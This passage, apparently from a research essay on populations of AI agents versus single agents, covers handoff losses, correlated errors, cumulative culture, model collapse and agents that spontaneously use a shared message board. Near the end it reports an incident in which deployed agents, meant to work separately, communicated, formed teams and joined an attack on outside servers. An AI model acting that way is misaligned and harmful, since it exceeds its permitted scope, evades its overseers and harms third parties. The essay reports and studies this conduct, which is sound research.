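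The last column shows that one transaction per agent is too few. Handing off less often reduces handoff loss. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), where h is the handoff loss, λ is the extra loss per token of context and k is the number of tokens per step. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. With five transactions each, the agents beat a single agent on tasks of about eight or more transactions, rather than 22 or more.

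Tran and Kiela's argument corresponds to the case where λ is zero. If a long context causes no extra mistakes, handoffs only add losses, so a single agent should do the whole ledger, however long it is. Tang and colleagues' theorem leaves out both long contexts and handoff losses, so it is about the benefit of repeated attempts, not of splitting work. Meyerson and colleagues made the handoff loss almost zero by passing on the position of every disk. This was necessary because a million handoffs with a loss of 0.02 each would have left no realistic chance of success.

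Progress in AI doesn't necessarily favour either a single agent or a group. Better models should make fewer mistakes in long contexts, which helps the single agent. If λ halves, the crossover in the example moves from 22 transactions to 42. But better models may also write better summaries, and if the handoff loss halves too, the crossover returns to 22.

### A test with real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, check computer-generated ledgers. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction or released money held by an earlier entry. These entries gave only a reference number, so the agent had to look back for the amount. Anchan and Sen measured how the single agent's mistakes increased as its context grew and how much was lost in a handoff. They used these measurements to predict how often a chain of agents, each handling five transactions, would succeed, and compared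 the predictions with the results on 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Chain of agents: predicted | Chain of agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees, because one mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. The chain is still more accurate when scored on the final balance, at 64% against 49% for 20 transactions and 10% against 0% for 100.

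The predictions are close for such a simple model, but Anchan and Sen settled on their method of analysis after they had finished all the runs. They also didn't test the crossover, which they predicted at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledger they tried had 20. Resources weren't matched exactly either. At 20 transactions, the chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of its notes. At 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent had to read ten times as many as the chain.

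The ledgers also made it unusually easy to write good notes. No later entry referred back more than twelve transactions, so the designers knew exactly what the next agent would need, and they instructed the agents to put the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions in every note. Notes on a half-finished research project are rarely as good, because the writer doesn't know which failed experiment will turn out to be important.

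What counts as a failure also matters. In an earlier experiment, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic was about as good with 63,000 tokens of context as with 107, but with the longest context, a quarter of its responses left out the answer line the instructions asked for. Repeating the instruction near the end might fix this with fewer resources than adding another agent.

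Splitting work among agents can also limit how long errors persist, a benefit that success rates on ledgers don't capture. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) calculates how many findings survive when agents summarise for an orchestrator. If an agent given b findings retains each with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is at most one, then passing N findings through k layers of agents leaves C^k × N^(1−δ) of them, so extra layers can't increase the number that survive. But an error in a temporary agent's context disappears with that agent, whereas an error in the orchestrator's context stays there.

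As in the ledger example, whether a group or a single agent keeps more findings depends heavily on how quickly the share kept falls as the number of findings grows. If agents keep 95% of ten findings but only 30% of a hundred, an agent working alone on a hundred will keep 30. Ten agents with ten findings each, whose summaries go to an orchestrator that also keeps 95%, will keep about 90.

None of this really requires more than one agent. A single agent could write itself a note after every five transactions, clear its context and carry on. Anchan and Sen make a similar point about tasks with many branches, where they call the second agent "incidental". Their experiment is good evidence that fresh contexts help, but it doesn't show whether several agents are better than one.

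In an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues, the abilities of the individual agents made a large difference. When an expert divided up a task about investors' transactions, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 at a slightly higher cost. The same division raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, only from 22.1 to 22.6. Fresh contexts prevent mistakes caused by long contexts, but they can't help an agent that already fails at short ones. This counts against the more optimistic versions of the patchwork hypothesis, because the group needed agents that were good at every piece and a person who knew how to divide the task.

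### When copies make the same mistake

Repeated attempts work well in Tang and colleagues' theorem because the mistakes are independent. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Voting can't remove these shared errors.

Suppose that each copy gets a question wrong 10% of the time. On 30% of questions, all copies give the same answer, which is right or wrong with the usual probabilities. On the rest they make mistakes independently. If three copies vote, the majority is wrong with probability

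0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.028 = 0.0496,

where 0.028 is the chance that at least two of three independent copies are wrong. Five copies reduce this to about 3.6% and eleven to about 3.0%. A thousand copies can't get below 3%, because on 3% of questions everybody agrees on the wrong answer. If there were no shared failures, eleven copies would be wrong only about three times in ten thousand.

On a single question, the same extra computing can run more copies or let one copy think for longer. In this example, the single copy beats any number of copies if longer thinking reduces its error rate to 2%, but five copies do better if its error rate stays at 5%.

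Long tasks are much more sensitive to shared failures. In the million-move puzzle, if calls go wrong on one move in a thousand and 1% of these errors affect every copy, about ten moves will go wrong however many copies vote. Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem. When they accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two calls were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Discarding such answers made these shared errors less common, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

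Agents that read each other's answers may do even worse, because a mistake can spread. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to eight copies of one model, which discussed questions for three rounds. With larger models, adding agents often improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, while groups of small models never reliably beat a single one. The researchers padded the discussions to the same length to check that long contexts weren't responsible for the decline. On abstract algebra, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight.

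These numbers are less precise than they look because Li and colleagues used only 17 questions per subject and asked each one three times. Four agents gave 37 correct answers out of 51 and eight gave 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The general pattern is plausible, but the best group size remains unknown.

A population is useful here only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Different models should have fewer mistakes in common, but many companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may learn the same errors.

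### Debates inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group by arguing with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai, James Evans and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They propose that reinforcement learning leads models to reason by simulating a conversation among several viewpoints, which they call a society of thought.

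They collected answers to 8,262 problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and graduate-level science. Two of their models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used four models trained to follow instructions: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify signs of conversation in the text, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations.

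After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions and answers on the same problems, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning repeatedly objected to its own earlier ideas, while DeepSeek-V3's continued without objections and reached the wrong answer. Such behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

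To test whether this conversation affects accuracy, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model while it played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number from a few given ones. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity inside a neural network into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" when people expressed surprise or realisation. Strengthening it raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

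This is good evidence that something about the way the model writes affects how well it reasons. But conversation in general seems to be only a small part of it, because strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by just 4.2 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. The "Oh!" feature helped far more, and it also made the model check its results against the target much more often. A person working alone can also say "oh, that's wrong" and go back over a sum.

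In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on Countdown with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format but not conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, while questions and disagreements became more common. Reconciliation hardly increased, and changes of perspective became rarer again late in training. The researchers suggest that the different approaches competed rather than worked together.

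Before reinforcement learning, they also trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, and the one trained on monologues reached 28%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. So dialogue seems to be a useful starting point, although a Qwen model without this earlier training eventually caught up. The dialogues may also have contained more false starts and corrections than the monologues, which could explain the benefit.

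### Several perspectives or one style?

The reasoning text could sound like a debate because the model represents several perspectives, each with its own knowledge and habits. Or a single process could be checking itself and writing in the style of a debate, because people often write that way when they disagree. The researchers' method of counting conversations doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, even though people often say this to themselves.

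Gemini 2.5 Pro also described the personality and expertise of each supposed speaker, and the researchers tested how well it could tell speakers apart in transcripts of human debates. It estimated the number of speakers well, even without their names. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would invent a second speaker when one person argues both sides, as a sceptic thinks a reasoning model does.

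Speakers with separate perspectives should make different mistakes. Researchers could test for this by asking a model to continue its reasoning from each supposed speaker's point of view and checking whether the errors overlap less than those of ordinary repeated attempts. There is reason to expect a lot of overlap, because all the speakers come from the same weights and each can see everything the others have written. Kim, Lai and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their experiments make it likely that the debate contributes to the model's reasoning, but self-correction explains the results at least as well as a society of speakers does.

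### What one model cannot take over

One model can already replace some groups of agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) replaced groups of three or four agents with a single agent, turning each member's instructions into a skill for that agent. One such group had an agent to break down the problem, another to solve it and a third to check the answer. Across three benchmarks, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy ranged from two points below the group's to four points above. The evidence is thin because all the tests used GPT-4o mini, and on the programming benchmark "accuracy" only meant that the code had valid syntax.

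This worked only up to a certain number of skills. Li found that beyond that number, the agent got much worse at choosing among them, especially if several had similar descriptions. Sorting the skills into categories helped. A large organisation might therefore still need departments, even if one model does all the work.

This somewhat weakens the patchwork hypothesis. If developers can train one model to imitate a group that works well, the group's lead may not last. The group may even speed up its replacement by providing training examples. Evans's broader population argument holds up better because it treats intelligence as social whether the society is inside one model or spread across many. But it is also harder to test if a group's success and a single model's success both count as evidence for it.

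Li also describes groups that a single agent can't faithfully reproduce. Their members may run on different models, work independently, pursue opposing goals or have private information. Independent work is the easiest of these to recreate, since a program can call one model many times in separate contexts. Different models are more interesting because they can reduce shared failures. A population of different models could also contain knowledge that no single member could gain by thinking longer.

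Private information may be the most lasting reason to have many agents. A hospital and an insurer can each have an agent with access to information the other must not see, and a better model doesn't remove the need to keep the agents separate. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't apply here because no single agent has the whole context. But the law on medical records is what requires this separation, and it would do so even if each agent were already an AGI.

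## Can populations of agents build up knowledge over generations?

Most experiments that compare groups of agents with single agents end after one task, but human groups owe much of their advantage to building up knowledge over generations. A child can learn in a few years arithmetic that took adults many centuries to invent, and then spend a working life adding to it. Evans and colleagues base much of their case on this process, which began with language and writing and which they expect AI agents to continue.

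In cumulative culture, also called the ratchet, each generation keeps what it inherits and improves some of it. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, applies the term only to knowledge or technology that no individual could have invented alone. Many animals pass on local habits, such as ways of using tools or singing, but only humans seem to build improvements on earlier improvements. In mathematics, for example, people needed arithmetic to develop algebra and algebra to develop calculus.

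Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, treat innovation as the product of a whole society. They argue that its rate depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they do so, and how much they differ in what they know and do. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, add that increasing any of these can also hinder innovation. People with too many connections start to think alike, and accurate copying makes them even more alike. But people who differ too much cannot understand each other well enough to combine their ideas.

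If the same holds for AI agents, a population could have an advantage that grows with time, even over a member that does better on any single task.

### How many learners does a skill need?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians seem to have once had some of the missing tools and lost them. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) suggests that Tasmanians lost tools because the pool of people to learn from had become too small.

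In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, the copying loss. Learners also make different mistakes, and β measures how widely their results spread. Occasionally a lucky mistake produces something better than the original. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On average, the best of N draws from it lies β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common result. The next generation copies only that best learner, so average skill changes from one generation to the next by

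−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying loss pulls skill down, while variety and numbers push it up. Skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577).

| α/β | Learners needed for skill to improve |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |
| 14 | about 675,000 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 people learning any given craft. A craft with a ratio of 8 would slowly improve among 4,000 learners but decline among 800. A simpler craft with a ratio of 5 would improve in both groups. This fits the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished.

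The model explains how a group could lose a useful skill without anyone deciding to give it up, but it is hard to test. Nobody had measured α and β for bone tools, though Henrich hoped experiments would. Archaeologists also disagree about parts of the record. Henrich counts fishing among the lost skills but notes a rival theory that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that early studies found more complex culture in larger and better connected populations, but later ones found benefits only up to a point.

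Mesoudi adds a limit on how far skill can improve. If copying loss grows with the amount there is to learn, for example as c times the skill level, improvement stops when skill reaches β(0.577 + ln N)/c. Ten times as many learners raise this limit by only 2.3β/c. The growing amount there is to learn may already be affecting people. Over the twentieth century, the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 to about 38 because their training took longer.

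The model looks discouraging for AI agents that are copies of one another, since they tend to make the same mistakes, so β would be small. Halving β raises a ratio of 7 to 14 and the population needed from about 616 to about 675,000. A thousand near-identical agents might therefore do worse than a thousand people, even if each agent copied as accurately as a person.

### What exact copying changes

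Learners in Henrich's model watch an expert and work out what to do, whereas an agent can copy a file. Perfect copying makes both α (the average loss of skill in copying) and β (the variation between learners' copies) zero, so skill stays the same in a population of any size. Such a population would neither lose nor gain skill through copying errors, so improvements would have to come from agents deliberately trying something new. Henrich gives deliberate experiments a small role because he thinks most people in a traditional society could not improve a canoe or a bow by their own reasoning. That assumption may not hold for agents that write software.

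Exact copying also lets a population keep a backup. With a ratio of 7, only about one copy in 1,100 is better than the original. Ten learners who rely only on their own copies will lose skill in almost every generation. If they can return to the original whenever all ten copies are worse, they will never lose skill and will find an improvement about once in 110 generations. Since software agents can complete a generation in minutes, even a small population could improve steadily.

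A backup helps only if somebody can tell which version is better. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that Henrich assumes imitators always identify the most skilled person and are never misled by prestige or conformity. A population of agents can find the fastest of ten sorting programs by timing them, but it has no test that simple for finding the best of ten housing policies, so it might keep the most persuasive one.

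Working code is therefore ideal for agents to inherit, because it copies exactly and they can run it to see if it works. *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that save code for materials science and chemistry as reusable skills. With GPT-5, the system succeeded on 93.3% of attempts at a set of research tasks, compared with 35.4% for a version that could not search the web or debug its code. But the system ran this test with all its memory tools turned off, so accumulated skills cannot explain the result. Searching and debugging alone were enough to reach 89.7%.

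Mesoudi's ceiling is also less of a problem for agents in one respect, because a new copy of a model has everything in the original's weights and doesn't need twenty years of schooling. But whatever an agent learns while working exists only in its context, and passing it on in a summary reintroduces copying loss.

### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the player has done everything else correctly. The player isn't told any of this in advance, including the goal. A row of five marks shows the player's progress.

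For each game, Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain wrote a new note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting situation changed with every life, so a note was useful only if it contained rules rather than a list of moves.

The chains did learn. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents with no information scored 1.96 marks on average, while agents in the second half of a chain scored 3.77. The single agent did better, averaging 4.41 over the same lives. All six models showed the same pattern, and the eighth agent in a chain typically did about as well as the single agent did in its third or fourth life.

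To find out where the knowledge went, Liu changed what the players and the writers of the notes could see. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten games where the chain had lost most:

| What the player has | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of all earlier lives | 4.29 |
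| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all the lives itself, so replacing the agent did no harm. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules only become clear when a player compares several lives. If the first agent doesn't realise that a flickering lamp matters, it leaves the lamp out of its note, and the second agent can't compare that observation with its own. Asking the agents to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

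Choosing the ten worst games probably exaggerates the effect, since some will have made the list through bad luck. Across all 56 games, notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, which is still more than half. Tasmanian toolmakers had no such remedy, because a person can't hand an apprentice a complete record of a working life. The remedy will be harder to use over many generations, because a model's context can hold the records of eight lives but not eight thousand.

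These results are good evidence that agents can gain knowledge that was not in their training data. Liu's games use made-up words and rules, so no agent could have recalled the answers, and the row of marks gave reliable feedback. People designed the rules with the help of a coding agent, so the knowledge was new only to the players. But the players still had to discover it by acting on a changing world, which is much of what Farrell and colleagues say large models cannot do.

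The chains don't meet Mesoudi's strict standard, though, because an individual working alone did better. They also leave out the part of Henrich's model that makes population size matter, because each generation had only one agent and no agent could pick the best of several notes. In Tessler and colleagues' (2021) human experiment, which inspired Liu's design, chains of people learned to play video games about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. The two experiments used different games, so it isn't clear that people write better notes than agents.

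Chains of agents behave differently when they can't check what they pass on against the world. Perez and colleagues (2024) had language models play a version of the telephone game, in which each model retells a text it received from the previous one, and found that the texts drifted towards certain favoured forms. Theories of iterated learning predict this. If learners see only what the previous learner produced, the chain gradually loses the original evidence and moves towards what the learners already expected. A text passed along such a chain of language models would eventually depend more on the models' expectations than on the original text.

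The agents in Liu's chains got feedback in every life, but they repaired the notes slowly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the next writer kept a correct fact 89% of the time, but added a missing fact only 14% of the time and corrected a false one only 16% of the time.

### Selection on prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested the part that Liu's chains lacked. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. The agents didn't communicate, had no memory, and never learned how the market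 worked.

In both markets, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, so they needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the other, there was no fine, but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens per answer to make a profit. In a neutral condition without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random every round.

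| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% |

The neutral condition shows how much accuracy could change without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points there, half as much as in the market with fines. The rise isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs, this is weak evidence that accuracy didn't really rise. Claude may tend to write longer, more careful prompts when asked for a variation. The difference between the two rises isn't an exact measure of selection's effect, because the neutral condition produced nearly three times as many new prompts. Still, the market with fines ended up more accurate than the neutral condition (p = 0.041), so selection seems to have contributed.

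The winning prompts contained advice such as "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Claude could already do long multiplication, and this advice is common in its training data. The population therefore found a good way to use the model's existing knowledge without adding to it. The environment's check was perfectly reliable, since the answer to a multiplication is either right or wrong.

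Where the market charged for tokens, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread, and agents mostly stopped showing their working. The population got better at saving tokens, which the market rewarded, but its arithmetic collapsed as a side effect. A ratchet needs a check on whether answers are right, and many customers can see what an agent costs more easily than they can judge its answers.

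This market also lost much of its variety. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from just one of the original 20, which never happened under random replacement. Selection often reduces variety, but the loss makes later improvement harder if conditions change and the discarded prompts contained something useful.

An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had no neutral condition. Their agents played the donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player receives more than the giver loses. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived, and new agents formed strategies after hearing the survivors' advice. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't separate the effect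 of selection from a model's general tendency to rewrite strategies in one direction. The payoffs did test the agents' strategies. But human writing is full of advice about generosity and reciprocity, so the agents' cooperation is weak evidence that they learned anything new.

### A world full of notes

In human culture, nobody assigns the problem or decides in advance what counts as progress. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes closer to this. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, exchange energy, send messages and have offspring. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps, but a run can last 3,000. Agents can also leave notes that others may read, change or destroy long after the writer has died.

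The researchers used Claude models to judge which earlier notes each note built on and how new it was. In the standard condition, the longest line of descent averaged 175 notes. One line began with records of first meetings, continued with proposals to work together, and led to a detailed plan for sharing energy. When agents could write notes but not see any, lines of descent stayed short and the notes were simpler.

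This control shows that agents build on notes when they can read them, but not whether doing so makes them better at anything. Claude counted a note as a descendant only if it reused or referred to an earlier one, which agents can hardly do with notes they can't see. Survival is the obvious measure of whether notes help, and populations that could read them lasted 1,671 steps on average, compared with 2,251 for those that couldn't. The researchers think the agents without notes may have coped better because they had less to process. There were five runs per condition and the results varied widely, so the notes may not have been harmful, but these results don't suggest that they helped populations survive.

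Very few notes contained anything new. In the standard condition, Claude gave most notes a novelty score of zero and only 0.21% a high score. A high score meant only that a note differed from earlier ones in the same run. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" got the maximum of 5 because it was among the first. The agents' wikis, manifestos and energy-sharing schemes also resemble ideas people have often written about, so the agents more likely reproduced them than invented them.

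Nothing in the environment tested the notes either. Agents that failed to find food starved, but writing a note used no resources, and a useless or false note could last forever. So the agents could build long traditions with little pressure for those traditions to be correct. Human cultures do this too, and the length of a tradition isn't evidence that it works.

### Training on model output

A population could keep its knowledge in the models' weights instead of in notes, by training each generation of models on what the last one wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that doing this indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, which they call model collapse. In one test, they gave the models a passage about medieval architecture, and by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits, according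 to a Nature Asia press release.

Rare knowledge is especially easy to lose. Suppose one text in a thousand describes a technique, and the next model trains on a thousand texts drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them describes the technique. If later models train only on their predecessors' output, the technique will probably never return. This resembles the Tasmanian case, except that a technique can be lost just because it is uncommon, even if it is easy to learn.

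Later work showed that training on model output does not always lead to collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes between replacing the old data in every generation and adding new data to it. A simple example shows how much this difference matters. The "model" is just an estimate of people's average height. The first estimate comes from 100 real people, whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so it will typically be off by about 1 centimetre. Each later generation uses 100 heights generated from the latest estimate.

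If the new heights replace the old ones, every generation adds an independent error of about the same size. After 100 generations, the typical error is √100 × 1, or 10 centimetres. If the heights accumulate instead, the newest batch makes up only half the data in the second generation, a third in the next, and so on. The variance of the error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

square centimetres, which never exceeds 1.645. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 centimetres, even though the share of real heights falls towards zero.

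Real language models are much more complicated than an average, so the example doesn't guarantee that accumulation will protect them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulate, models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse if they are mathematically well behaved, but that some models can still collapse badly. There is less disagreement about training only on synthetic data, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says makes collapse inevitable.

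Keeping the original human record is therefore an easy and sensible precaution for a population of agents. It prevents some losses but produces no new knowledge. The height estimate never becomes more accurate than it was in the first generation, because the heights a model makes up contain no new information about real people.

Model output can still improve a model if something outside the model sorts good output from bad, as the proof checker did for AlphaProof. Shumailov and colleagues also do not rule out training on model output if developers filter it carefully.

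### A population that checks its own work

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tested whether models can filter each other's solutions. Four small models from different developers, each with one to four billion weights, worked independently on generated mathematics problems. A solution survived only if all the other models accepted it. The models then ranked the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared memory. After every 1,024 accepted solutions, the models trained on that memory. The problems became harder or easier depending on how well the group did.

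Zhuang tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, and were 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than those from the best of six other methods for training on generated data. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version of the system | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before any of this training | about 41% |
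| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking the accepted solutions | 47.8% |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without peer checking, the population ended up worse than it started. Zhuang doesn't stress this comparison, but it may be the paper's most important result, because it suggests the same process can build up or erode knowledge depending on what passes the filter. Mixed groups also improved faster and further than groups of models of similar size, as the collective brain hypothesis predicts.

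Peer checking probably worked so well because mathematics has definite answers. Four models that make different mistakes are unlikely to agree on a wrong number. Even in mathematics, unanimous approval can't catch mistakes that all the models share, and on questions of judgment the models might agree for the wrong reasons. Zhuang also warns that training on a common memory could make the models more alike. The peer check would then become less reliable as the population came to depend on it more.

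It isn't clear that the population learned anything that its members didn't already know between them. The two weakest models improved most, as they would if stronger models were teaching them. The strongest model's gain of 8.8 points is harder to explain this way, but training may have made it more consistently use correct methods that it already used sometimes. People already knew the answers to all the test questions. Some of the relative gains are also small in absolute terms. One model improved by 63% on a 30-question competition paper, but its score only rose from 3.0% to 4.9%, or about half a question.

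To meet Mesoudi's standard, the group would have to solve problems that no member could have learned to solve alone with the same amount of training. Average scores can't show this, so researchers would have to identify each problem the group newly solved and give every model many attempts at it, both before and after an equal amount of training alone.

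## Do agents organise themselves when nobody tells them to?

In most of the groups described so far, researchers or companies chose the members and decided who could talk to whom. If populations of agents become more capable only when someone designs them this way, people can at least choose whether to build them. The most worrying version of the population argument, in which nobody designs the group, would be much more plausible if agents could find one another and divide up work by themselves.

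Agents have already organised themselves to some extent outside experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents communicated, formed teams and took part in an attack on outside servers, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Controlled experiments can show more clearly when agents start to cooperate and whether cooperating makes them better at anything.

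### Five copies and a message board

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions each. (One of the researchers, Michael Muthukrishna, also helped develop the collective brain hypothesis.) Every function turned six numbers into one, but only three of the six affected the result. In the main experiment, an agent could choose eight inputs per function and see the outputs. It then had to write code that predicted the outputs for 4,096 new inputs. Its score on each function was

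1 / (1 + mean squared error),

so perfect predictions scored 1. The researchers scaled the functions so that always answering zero would score about 0.5.

All five agents had the same eight functions, but nobody told them so. In one condition they worked alone. In the other, their instructions contained an extra sentence saying that a shared message board was available. The instructions didn't ask for cooperation, and they gave each agent the goal of raising its own average score. Nine of the 13 models used the board:

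| Model | Score alone | Messages per group | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
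| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |

GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5) never posted. Models that did better alone tended to post more, but only the first three in the table gained much from it. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, which means its mean squared error fell from about 0.59 to about 0.06.

The models used the board very differently. In most Fable runs, agents found the board empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, when it was too late to help anyone. Sol and Astra agents typically began with their own plans and shared observations later. In an Argon run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe in detail, the agents started planning before they had used up their queries. They agreed to wait while one of them tested which inputs mattered, and then ran tests that complemented each other. Without being assigned roles,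 one agent proposed which inputs interacted, two others built models of those interactions, and another combined the results. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it may be tidier than most. But across all ten runs, requests for action made up about twice as large a share of Argon's messages as of Sol's or Astra's.

### Was it just more data?

Five agents with eight observations each can pool 40 observations of every function. A single agent allowed 40 queries would have at least as much information and could plan its queries without sending any messages. A fair comparison would give the group and the single agent the same total budget, but Eichhorn and colleagues compared the group with agents that had only eight observations each, so part of the gain must come from having more data.

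The best evidence on the size of this part comes from five models that were also tested with 4, 16 and 32 queries per function. For Sol and Astra, the board helped most with 8 and 16 queries, and the benefit largely disappeared with 32. An agent with 32 queries already has nearly as many observations as a group with eight each can pool, so this pattern is what we'd expect if the board mainly made up for missing data.

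But agents also posted less when they had 32 queries, and only 46% of Sol agents read a message from another agent when all the functions were the same. The board may have stopped helping because they used it less. The study reports scores for agents working alone only when they had eight queries, so we can't tell whether one agent with 32 does as well as five with eight. It also tested Argon, which gained the most, only with eight queries.

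Sol and Astra groups gained little with four queries per agent, even though each group could pool 20 observations per function. Their agents often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions. When they did notice, they kept talking. With 16 queries per agent, Sol groups that shared functions and those that didn't posted about the same number of messages before first reading one from another agent. After that, groups posted an average of 31.8 messages if they shared all their functions and 7.7 if they shared none.

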